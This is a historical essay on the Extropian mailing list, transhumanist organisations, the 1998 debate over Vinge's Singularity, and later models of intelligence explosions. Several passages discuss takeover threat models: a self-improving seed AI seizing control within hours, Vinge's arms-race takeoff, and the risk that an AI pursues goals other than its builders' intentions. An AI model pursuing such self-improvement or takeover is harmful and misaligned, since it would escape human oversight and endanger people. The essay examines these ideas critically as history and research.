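Many people disliked the list's tone. Hughes describes frequent abusive attacks on anyone who disagreed, and says that some women left because of an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. In 2001 a reader who signed himself Dave, a former professor of computer graphics, wrote that the list seemed full of "techno-religious ideologues" and that he threw away nine-tenths of the messages unread. Even Finney (2004), in *POLL*, called the list's many political posts useless and invited members to rank the movement's principles instead. He ranked rational thinking first and optimism last.

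Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, proposed a more productive way to disagree. His article for *Extropy*, *Idea futures* (Hanson, 1992), suggested letting people bet on disputed questions in science and technology, such as whether cryonics could work. Suppose a coupon that pays $1 if a claim proves true by a certain date is trading at 30 cents. That price implies roughly a 30% chance that the claim will prove true by then. Someone who thinks the real chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each coupon, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People who know something make money from those who are merely loud. In a later summary, also called *Idea Futures*, Hanson complained that the media reward pundits for telling good stories and supporting one another, and proposed treating the market odds as the best expert consensus.

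The scheme suits some questions better than others. If a claim will take thirty years to settle and money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid then is worth only 23 cents today. A coupon on a claim that everyone considers 80% likely would sell for about 19 cents, unless the stakes themselves earned interest. Somebody also has to judge the outcome. And no one can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a market is little use for the question that later divided these communities most.

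In 1993 members set up the Hawthorne Exchange, a market where they traded shares in one another's reputations. One trader complained that prices reflected skill at fixing them and had almost nothing to do with reputation. Most of the shares belonged to the people they represented, so there was often no real buyer or seller. When someone proposed similar schemes for another list, May (1997), in *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, cited the Extropians as evidence that such schemes were far too complicated. Hanson's idea of betting on forecasts did better. David McFadzean and two colleagues presented a play-money version for the web at the 1995 conference, and the practice became a lasting habit among the rationalists.

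### The poll of 2002

Hughes cites the best figures on who the Extropians were, from a poll of the list in February and March 2002. Of those who answered, more than 80% were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% were libertarians or anarchists. A longer copy of his essay, *The Politics of Transhumanism*, adds that 18% were liberal or left-wing in the American sense and 5% were conservative or moderate. It also reports that 30% of respondents made less than $10,000 a year, many of them presumably students, and 24% made $100,000 or more.

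The poll also included a question about when the next breakthrough or upheaval would radically reshape the future of humanity. The average answer was 2017, while 21% of respondents expected no such event, only equal acceleration in every field.

The respondents chose themselves, so the poll shows that these opinions were common among people keen enough to answer, but not how common they were on the whole list. If libertarians were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up 56% of respondents but only 39% of subscribers. The poll also missed people who had already left, so it can't show whether the list's manners had driven women away.

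The average date may well be later than the typical respondent expected, because nobody could name a year before 2002 and a few very late answers would pull the average up. The forecast also deserves little credit for anticipating the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The question was so loose that any kind of upheaval could count as the predicted breakthrough.

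### Moravec and the critics

Hans Moravec, who directed the mobile robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the keynote at the first conference, in 1994. He spoke about the age of robots, and he expected robots would inevitably supersede human beings. The year before, the cultural critic Mark Dery had asked him what this would mean for society. In the exchange, which Goertzel reprints, Moravec called the question largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that misery and failure had always been part of life on Earth, and that in the long run only what survived would matter. He asked whether anyone now minds that the dinosaurs are extinct. When Dery said he wouldn't compare failed reptiles with the poorest people in society, Moravec replied that he would.

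This argument is weak because suffering matters to whoever is suffering, even if it is as old as life, and the dinosaurs' fate presumably mattered to them. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate but still found the remark revealing, because it clashed with More's picture of a future superman overflowing with benevolence.

More and Moravec also disagreed about who would inherit the future. More wanted people to become posthuman themselves, and in his principles he wrote of humans finally merging with their machines. Moravec's robots could succeed humanity even if no human survived in them. Anyone who has paid to be frozen in the hope of waking up has good reason to care about the difference, although both men called what they foresaw progress.

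The journalist Ed Regis attended the 1994 conference, and his profile "Meet the Extropians" in *Wired* that October made the group much better known. In 1996 Paulina Borsook, a *Wired* contributor, debated More on the magazine's website and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She extended this criticism to the rest of Silicon Valley in her book *Cyberselfish*. Dery's book *Escape Velocity* described people who wanted to leave their flesh behind as "body-loathing".

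More had already answered some of this when he spoke to McClellan. He said that he liked his body a lot and that people would just want better ones. That seems a fair reply to Dery, since people who want to repair something do not necessarily hate it. More also responded to the charge of elitism, saying that the benefits would trickle down to everyone in the long run. Goertzel thought this was plausible but probably wrong, and the Extropians wrote so little about it that he wondered how seriously they took it.

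Hughes added that belief in a Singularity suited libertarians because the Singularity, like the Second Coming, required no collective action. More rejected that attitude, at least in his written principles, where he condemned passive faith that God, the state or extraterrestrials would solve people's problems and told members to get to work.

### A more respectable movement

By the late 1990s many transhumanists, especially in Europe, wanted an organisation without the Extropians' politics. Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to provide one. Hughes dates the founding to 1997 and Bostrom to early 1998. Bostrom wrote that they wanted an organisation open to transhumanists of all political views, and a more mature and academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some earlier gatherings. The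 Association started a scholarly journal, and several dozen people worked by email on a Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of frequently asked questions.

The Declaration shares the Extropians' hopes, including an end to ageing and people's right to extend their own abilities. It differs on some other matters:

| | Extropian Principles 2.6 (1995) | Extropian Principles 3.0 (1998) | Transhumanist Declaration (1998–99) |
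|---|---|---|---|
| **Politics** | A free market, with power spread among independent agents | Any open society under the rule of law | No party, politician or platform |
| **Catastrophe** | Dismisses "doomsday predictions" about the environment | Expects growth and technology to ease pressure on the environment | Names extinction through disaster or war as a possible tragedy |
| **Decisions** | Markets and voluntary institutions | Piecemeal, voluntary experiments | Public debate, and a social order able to act on it |
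| **Whose welfare** | Mainly one's own, with goodwill to those who respect one's rights | Mainly one's own, with benevolence to others | That of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds |

Hughes slightly overstates the contrast on catastrophe, since both versions of the Principles favour cautious development of powerful technologies. But only the Declaration mentions extinction. The scholarly essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces transhumanist visions of the future from revolutionary change, through ethical enhancement, to the reduction of existential risk.

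The table also shows how More's views had changed. In version 3.0, he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, and dropped the line about evolving away from democracy. He wrote that people could pursue Extropian goals in many kinds of society, though not in theocracies or authoritarian states, and compared freedom without responsibility to an adolescent's demand. He removed *The Libertarian Idea* from his reading list and added works by Popper and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, but kept David Friedman's defence of a society without government and Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

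Hughes dates this revision to 2000 and presents it partly as a response to the growing number of non-libertarian transhumanists. But the text carries a 1998 copyright, so More was probably rewriting his principles while Bostrom's group was drafting the Declaration. More also contributed to the Association's documents and thanked Bostrom for comments on his own. After a tense start, the Extropy Institute formally joined the Association as an affiliate, and More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, became honorary vice-chairs. The two groups differed mostly over politics and presentation, and many people belonged to both.

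As the movement broadened, it had to decide whom to exclude. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi site promoting eugenics had joined a "webring", a chain of linked transhumanist websites. Some members wanted to expel it, while others said that anyone who claimed to be a transhumanist should be free to speak. The owner shut down the ring rather than remove the site, and a new ring banned racist material. In February 2002 the Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. Messages about race on the Extropians list, including one Bostrom sent in 1996, caused a scandal much later.

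### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

James Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, wanted to go further than the Declaration. He had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980, and he wrote about the Extropians as a political opponent. Soon after writing his essay he became the Association's secretary, and later its executive director. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued for "democratic transhumanism", which would leave people free to change their own bodies but rely on government to make the technologies safe and available to everyone.

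Much of his case was practical. Trade unions resist automation less when workers can count on retraining and welfare. Similarly, he thought, voters would accept life extension more readily if the state regulated and subsidized it. These measures might slow innovation at first but would make it more secure. Some projects, such as settling space, would need taxes, and people would not pay them while their own needs went unmet. He thought the Extropians defended liberty at the expense of equality and solidarity, and so had little hope of persuading a majority.

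The Extropians had reason to distrust the state. In 2001 President Bush appointed Leon Kass, a prominent opponent of human enhancement, to chair his Council on Bioethics. A government that can subsidise a treatment can usually also ban it. Greg Burch, a lawyer and one of the Extropians' leaders, told the 2001 conference that religious, green and socialist opponents had them surrounded. At the same conference Vita-More announced a coalition to defend new technology, which Hughes dismissed as little more than a press release. The two sides disagreed about whether voters who controlled enhancement would be more likely to support it or to stop it, and neither had much evidence.

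Some Extropians suspected Hughes of turning the Association into a vehicle for the left. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, answered with two polls of the Association's members. Libertarians of various kinds made up 23% in 2003 and 22% in 2005, and socialists 14% and 17%. Socialists were a minority, as he said, but adding progressives, greens, social democrats, American liberals and self-described radicals brings the left to 35% and 38%, well ahead of the libertarians. The questions differed from those in the Extropian poll, and members' opinions don't settle what the leadership was doing, but the Association clearly stood to the left of the old list.

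### What became of the organisations

In 2004 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, another member of Bush's council, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, a sign of how much more attention it now received. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with Hughes as its executive director, was founded the same year and gave the movement's more liberal wing a base for policy work.

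The Extropy Institute was fading by then. Finney noted in 2004 that the word "extropian" was out and that he was no longer sure what to call the people on the list. In 2006 the board voted unanimously to close the institute, declaring its mission "essentially completed". The closing letter defined that mission as developing a philosophy, encouraging debate and building a culture of activists, a more modest aim than the perpetual progress the group believed in. Fight Aging!'s sympathetic *Chapter's End* (2006) treated the announcement as a formality after the fact.

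The board wanted to promote More's "proactionary principle" instead. Strong forms of the precautionary principle restrict a new technology until its makers can show that it is safe. More wanted regulators to also count what people lose by going without the technology. That is reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but much less so when a single mistake could be irreversible.

The Association took the name Humanity+ in 2008 and still exists in 2026. Its executive director is Vita-More, the last president of the older and less respectable Extropy Institute. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* bases its formal definition on the one More wrote in 1990. Enthusiasts have scanned all 17 issues of *Extropy*, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. The old mailing list became extropy-chat.

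More has claimed a larger legacy, including Bitcoin, which he credits to Finney and several other Extropians. Finney was one of Bitcoin's first users, but he denied having invented it. More's claim that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson all took part in the list is better supported.

The FAQ is also still online, in a third version that keeps much of the older text. It says that many transhumanists expect both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology well within the first third of this century, and that experts seem to disagree more about whether and when superintelligence will arrive than about nanotechnology. AI has since advanced very quickly, but nobody has built Drexler's assembler.

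## The Extropians' 1998 argument over the Singularity

Vinge's Singularity was the biggest claim circulating among the Extropians, and in 1998 they spent several weeks scrutinising it. Robin Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley, organised the argument. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one point long enough for anyone to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September.

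I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited to comment, but none did. The commentators were mostly people from the Extropians' own circle, along with the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) promised to send Vinge and the commentators every message with "singularity" in its subject line, and passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make his answers slow or brief.

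### Would the future be unknowable?

Nick Bostrom began by separating three claims that people were making about the Singularity. *Verticality* means that technology at some point advances extremely fast. *Superintelligence* means that someone creates minds greater than human ones. *Unpredictability* means that nobody can know what comes afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom thought the third might well be false even if the other two were true. He also thought this claim discouraged people from thinking, because they would have no reason to try to make the world after the Singularity turn out well if they could know nothing about it.

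Bostrom based his own predictions on what the first superintelligence would want. He thought its builders would give it values, and that its intelligence would not lead it to revolt and choose nobler ones. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one. So he expected the future to depend on the values of whoever was most influential at the time. His conclusion depends on builders being able to give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom mentioned that they might fail, but only through a serious mistake. Many later researchers on alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, have thought that mistake very easy to make.

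Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had also found three meanings, though not quite the same ones. The Singularity could be a transformation into something beyond humanity, the point where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow, or a horizon past which prediction fails. He considered the first meaning the most dangerous because it overwhelmed people. Discussions would end with someone declaring the future unknowable, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to look further ahead.

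Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can and already have sciences of the mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Hal Finney added that even insects predict people well enough for some purposes. Butterflies, for example, avoid large animals, a few of which would try to catch them, and cockroaches thrive in kitchens.

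Michael Nielsen, a physicist at Caltech, thought Vinge's view needed three separate hypotheses. The first was that machines would dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered. The second was that their world would be incomprehensible. The third was that they would be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, which would make it pointless to work out what they might do. He doubted the first because very intelligent beings may not want power; the physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. He challenged the third by pointing to problems that computer scientists had proved no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. He argued that a superintelligence would face the same limits, and that people can discover more of them now.

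Vinge conceded much in his replies. He wrote that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument. He had also come to find a more familiar kind of superhuman plausible, one whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but could draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

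The critics mostly won this part of the argument. Vinge's softer claim is easier to accept but much vaguer, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against it.

### How fast would progress be?

With the question of unknowability largely set aside, Hanson (1998) made timing the central issue in *Singularity*. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build unimaginable minds if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge thought this was likely within decades and that the world would be transformed a few years later. Hanson asked why Vinge expected it so soon.

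A toy equation helps to show what they disagreed about. Let *I* be the ability of whoever is doing the research, starting at 1, and let *t* be time in decades. Suppose that

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*

The left side is the rate of improvement, and *p* sets how strongly that rate depends on current ability. All three curves below start at the same speed.

| Time | *p* = 2 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
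| Formula for *I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | e^*t* | (1 + *t*/2)² |
| 1 year | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 5 years | 2 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 9 years | 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | infinite | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 50 years | – | 148 | 12 |

If *p* is 2, ability doubles in five years, reaches 10 after nine and becomes infinite after ten. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite. If *p* is 0.5, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes how any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time in the mathematical model. After one year, though, the three curves differ by less than 1%, so an early record of progress provides very little evidence of which curve the world is on.

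In 1998, Hanson explained what *p* depends on. He asked readers to imagine an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter. Suppose it works at speed *I*, and each further 1% takes an amount of work equal to *I*^*d*. The engineer then completes 1% steps at a rate proportional to *I*^(1 − *d*). Each step adds an amount proportional to *I*, so *p* = 2 − *d*. People who expected an explosion assumed that the task stays equally hard, so *d* = 0 and *p* = 2. If the work grows in proportion to ability, *p* is 1, and if it grows faster than that, progress fades.

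He thought the work probably gets harder, because people take the easiest gains first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so an extra year of school eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a lot during the twentieth century, and computers had made engineers much more productive, but neither scores nor chips had improved at an accelerating rate. He noted that economic growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, while a century of ever faster calculating machines had barely affected growth.

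Finney replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to have a visible effect. He may well have been right, but that meant nobody could check the claim for decades.

World population is a reason for caution about equations like this one. The economist Michael Kremer modelled a world in which more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people. In Sandberg's summary, the model makes population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the case *p* = 2. The model fits much of history quite well, but by the 1970s population growth had fallen below the curve. Sandberg explained in a 1998 comment that parents who have a pension and expect their children to survive choose to have fewer.

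Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, thought forecasters tended to extrapolate whichever trend was about to peak. They had first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computer memory and speed. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling in height every five years. Chislenko also doubted that hardware alone would achieve much. If people could already simulate a small insect and had a million times more computing power in forty years, he wrote, they would get only "a lot of very fast insects".

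Vinge accepted the point about fashion but thought computing was different, because it might be what a superhuman mind needs. The insect objection has since weakened, because developers who trained much larger neural networks on more data got systems that could do new things, not just the old things faster. The developers also needed better designs and training methods, as Chislenko had said they would.

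### More's surge and Vinge's warning signs

Max More accepted that AI would reach human level at some point, but he doubted that a Singularity would follow. He pointed out that human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to increase it. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide a problem among themselves. A superintelligence would also still need money, cooperation and the results of experiments. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists saw much improvement in productivity. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

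The toy equation leaves out these delays. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for an experiment. Infinitely fast thinkers would finish it in one month, so progress could be at most ten times faster. Benford made a similar objection, saying that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity and that real systems always have such a term. Nielsen, in *Singularity*, thought this needed more evidence, because a superintelligence might find a way around the obstacle, or the interruption might be temporary. Both replies are fair, but they apply better to broken equipment than to the time a cell takes to grow.

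In reply, Vinge still based his case for speed on the analogy with natural selection from his 1993 essay, but he also described how he might turn out to be wrong. Under what he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the usefulness of software would grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power would add the same small amount. Large projects would keep failing because of their complexity, and analysts in 2050 would say this had been obvious all along.

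Vinge suggested watching how engineers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought a Singularity was more likely, and that the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, began to dominate AI research in about 2012. This shift matches the sign Vinge described, but it does not prove he was right that such a shift makes a Singularity more likely.

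Speed mattered to him partly because he thought a slow transition would be far safer, and he hoped for one. The deadliest case he could think of was a sudden takeoff during an arms race, with two states spying on each other's superintelligence programmes and taking ever larger risks in the final hours.

### Yudkowsky's strong Singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager, took the boldest position in the debate. He argued that a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite itself, could start out well below human level. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, and the final, runaway phase might take a fraction of a second. He thought human civilisation would not survive this, because its institutions depend on limits that superintelligence would remove.

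Hanson looked for an argument he could test and found one in an essay where Yudkowsky described a speed explosion, with computers taking over the work of making computers faster. Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth, but objected that far more people were designing chips than in earlier decades, and chips weren't improving proportionally faster. He argued that if companies doubled their research staff the next year, nobody would expect chip performance to double in half the time.

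Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of feedback, not as a technical argument. He said it was, if anything, too pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His confidence also rested on his belief that he could do it himself. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and something like a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a transhuman mind within five years, and that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year later. Hanson could do little to dispute this, since nobody else could check Yudkowsky's estimate of his own abilities.

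They disagreed about method as well. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity*, held that Vinge's idea was too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. He listed six matters on which facts could help, including how computing would progress, how a seed AI would develop and how society would react. This was sensible, and later researchers have worked in much the same way. But Yudkowsky (1998), in another message headed *Singularity*, also called the Singularity a real event that happens to civilisations and that Vinge had merely noticed, although Hanson was asking whether any such event would happen.

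Vinge admitted that he felt a great emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's comments, and he distrusted them partly for that reason. He observed that many successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, and that their success had not depended on whether it was true. On 15 September, when asked to bet, he ranked a "very hard takeoff" first. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage complex software.

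Hanson (1998) conceded the next day, writing "O.K. Uncle" in a message also headed *Singularity*. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis in mind, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had just suggested how to tell whether he was wrong. But Vinge had no model for predicting a date or a speed, and Yudkowsky had offered only an illustration.

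Few participants shared Yudkowsky's certainty. In *Singularity*, McCluskey (1998) doubted that more than half a dozen people anywhere met his criteria for believing in a strong Singularity. Yudkowsky wrote a parody of the King James Bible in which everyone sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession and nobody changes his mind. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that More edited with Natasha Vita-More, later reprinted part of the discussion as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). The reprint included eight of the commentators but not Yudkowsky.

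### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument ten years later. They had a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden burst of self-improvement. The collected texts, published under the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), run to about 730 pages.

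Yudkowsky thought that one AI might find a few crucial improvements to its own design and, within weeks or even hours, become clever enough to take over the world. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson imagined many people inventing and improving many technologies, each of which would help with the next.

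The two men differed more about whether a single project could leave everybody else behind than about how fast growth could be. Hanson himself could imagine a world economy that doubled every month or so. The answer depends on where improvements come from. If intelligence rests on a few deep insights, one group can find them and keep them secret. If it rests on thousands of small ones, the leader needs other people's discoveries about as much as they need the leader's, and rivals can stay close. Sandberg had anticipated this in 1998, when he argued that nobody would develop superintelligence without prior research, early prototypes and competing groups. An economist writing on Econlib agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

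So far the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies staying fairly close together, using similar methods and spending enormous sums. But Yudkowsky did better on one point, because general learning methods have succeeded where hand-entered knowledge did not. In 1998 Hanson named CYC, a database of common-sense facts that people typed in one by one, as an example of a smarter system. None of this shows what will happen when machines do most of the research, the stage they were mainly arguing about.

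In 2013 Yudkowsky partly did what Hanson had asked for in 1998. He wrote that the key issue was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believed in and say which historical observations would rule it out. He thought human evolution was evidence of high returns, since natural selection kept finding useful improvements as our ancestors' brains grew. But our ancestors did not design their bigger brains, so the record provides rather little evidence about how hard the design work would be.

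The philosopher David Thorstad made a fuller case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a working paper later published in a philosophy journal. He argued that the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person depended on implausible assumptions about growth. His reasons were that good ideas get harder to find, some steps in research are hard to speed up, and physical limits eventually apply. The standard example is the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

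Thorstad also answered the two best-known philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, and concluded that neither overcomes these reasons for doubt. Chalmers and Bostrom both have to explain why improvement would continue over a very wide range of ability. For example, an AI that reads every book in a week might improve a great deal that week, but it can't repeat that gain by reading them again.

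Thorstad is right that defenders need to argue for sustained growth, but the fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. In Hanson's example, progress accelerates as long as the work needed for each step grows more slowly than ability does. The chip figures don't settle this either, because chip designers' ability to do research did not double each time their chips did. The outcome depends on whether *d* is above or below 1 once AI systems do the research themselves.

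### Estimates of the feedback

By 2026 researchers had data on AI contributing to its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI systems completed under only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. More's question of why machines should do better than human scientists also has a partial answer. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas it now employs thousands.

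Economists usually measure the feedback by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the work, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done, *r* is 1/*d*. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, which make *p* roughly 1.2 to 1.5. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

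Hanson was right that easy gains run out, but they may not run out fast enough to stop an explosion. The estimates come from limited historical data on human researchers, though, and *r* could fall as the remaining ideas get harder. Chan and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who know the work first-hand but also have an interest in how people regard it. Even so, the group says that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

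Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research ability as a single quantity. On the usual model, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, work builds up on the tasks that still need humans, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

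He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, partly from measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran simulations across these uncertainties, an explosion occurred in 49% of them, so the historical trends give little reason to be confident either way. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

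More's point about experiments has held up better than most of the 1998 objections. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can do so quite easily in their main model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In that case, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers. Tadepalli's calculation leaves this problem out, so his 49% may be too high. But researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments how a large model will behave, and AI might find better ways to do this.

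Time is a separate obstacle, because a training run can last three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period, so ability can't become infinite in that time, however large each improvement is. A true mathematical singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite, as it is in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

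But growth can be explosive without reaching infinity. If ability in the toy equation with *p* = 2 changes only once a year, by a tenth of its square, it is only about 6 after ten years, when the smooth curve would have reached infinity. Five years later it is about 16,000. The delay makes a large difference to anyone who needs time to prepare, but it doesn't stop the growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that fixed lags of a few years between research and technological progress would postpone rapid change without preventing it.

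Ord also points out that the shape of growth depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence. Many recent models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency instead, and Ord notes that they describe a rapidly growing workforce more than a growing intelligence. Yudkowsky's 1998 complaint that models of speed left out the quality of thought still applies.

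More's case for a surge is even stronger outside software. An AI agent can change a training program and soon see whether it helped, whereas a biologist may have to wait for slow, noisy or expensive real-world results. People also have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Progress could therefore explode in some fields and remain fairly ordinary in others for years.

Hanson asked in 1998 why he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth. Several now exist, but they lack some of the most important numbers. Measuring the returns properly requires knowing how AI companies divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report these figures.

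## Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: from hastening superintelligence to fearing it, 1996 to 2005

In the 1998 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a Singularity would come very quickly. He also wanted it to, and had spent two years trying to hasten it. By 2003 he had concluded that the machine he planned to build could have killed everyone. His emails and essays from those years record the change in detail.

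### The case for hurrying

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and never went to college. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, he described reading in a library book by Vernor Vinge that history would pass beyond human understanding once people created minds greater than their own. He knew at once what he wanted to do with his life, and within months he had written "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites* (1996), written when he was 17, Yudkowsky recommended the essay to everyone on Earth and announced an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

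The essay opened with the speed explosion. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted a version in which the figures pointed to 2021 and Yudkowsky added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

He called this meaning of life "interim" because he did not know the real one. He later reconstructed his reasoning from 1997 in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008 that the website Read the Sequences reproduces. Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning. If it has none, he thought, every outcome is worth zero. If it has one, let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence and *N* the value of not building it. Then:

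- Expected value of building = *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × 0
- Expected value of not building = *p* × *N* + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second terms are the same, so only the case in which life has a meaning affects the choice. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people needed a superintelligence to find it. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was right or nothing was, and either way no one had grounds to object.

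Yudkowsky later thought he had been wrong to assume that "right" means whatever would compel any mind that understood it. Even if nothing would do that, people would still rather live than die, so the outcomes are not all equal to them. If survival is worth 100 to people and building the machine carries a 50% risk of extinction, the second terms become (1 − *p*) × 50 for building it and (1 − *p*) × 100 for not building it, and they no longer cancel.

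Yudkowsky also had more ordinary reasons to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day, and he thought a superintelligence could put a stop to it. He also expected nanotechnology to cause a war that might kill everyone, though the weapons he feared still do not exist. In March 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and he expected the war before 2015, so by his own estimates the war would come first unless somebody sped up AI development. Even if AI came first, he thought that how superintelligences would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He accepted that risk because he thought the alternatives were far worse.

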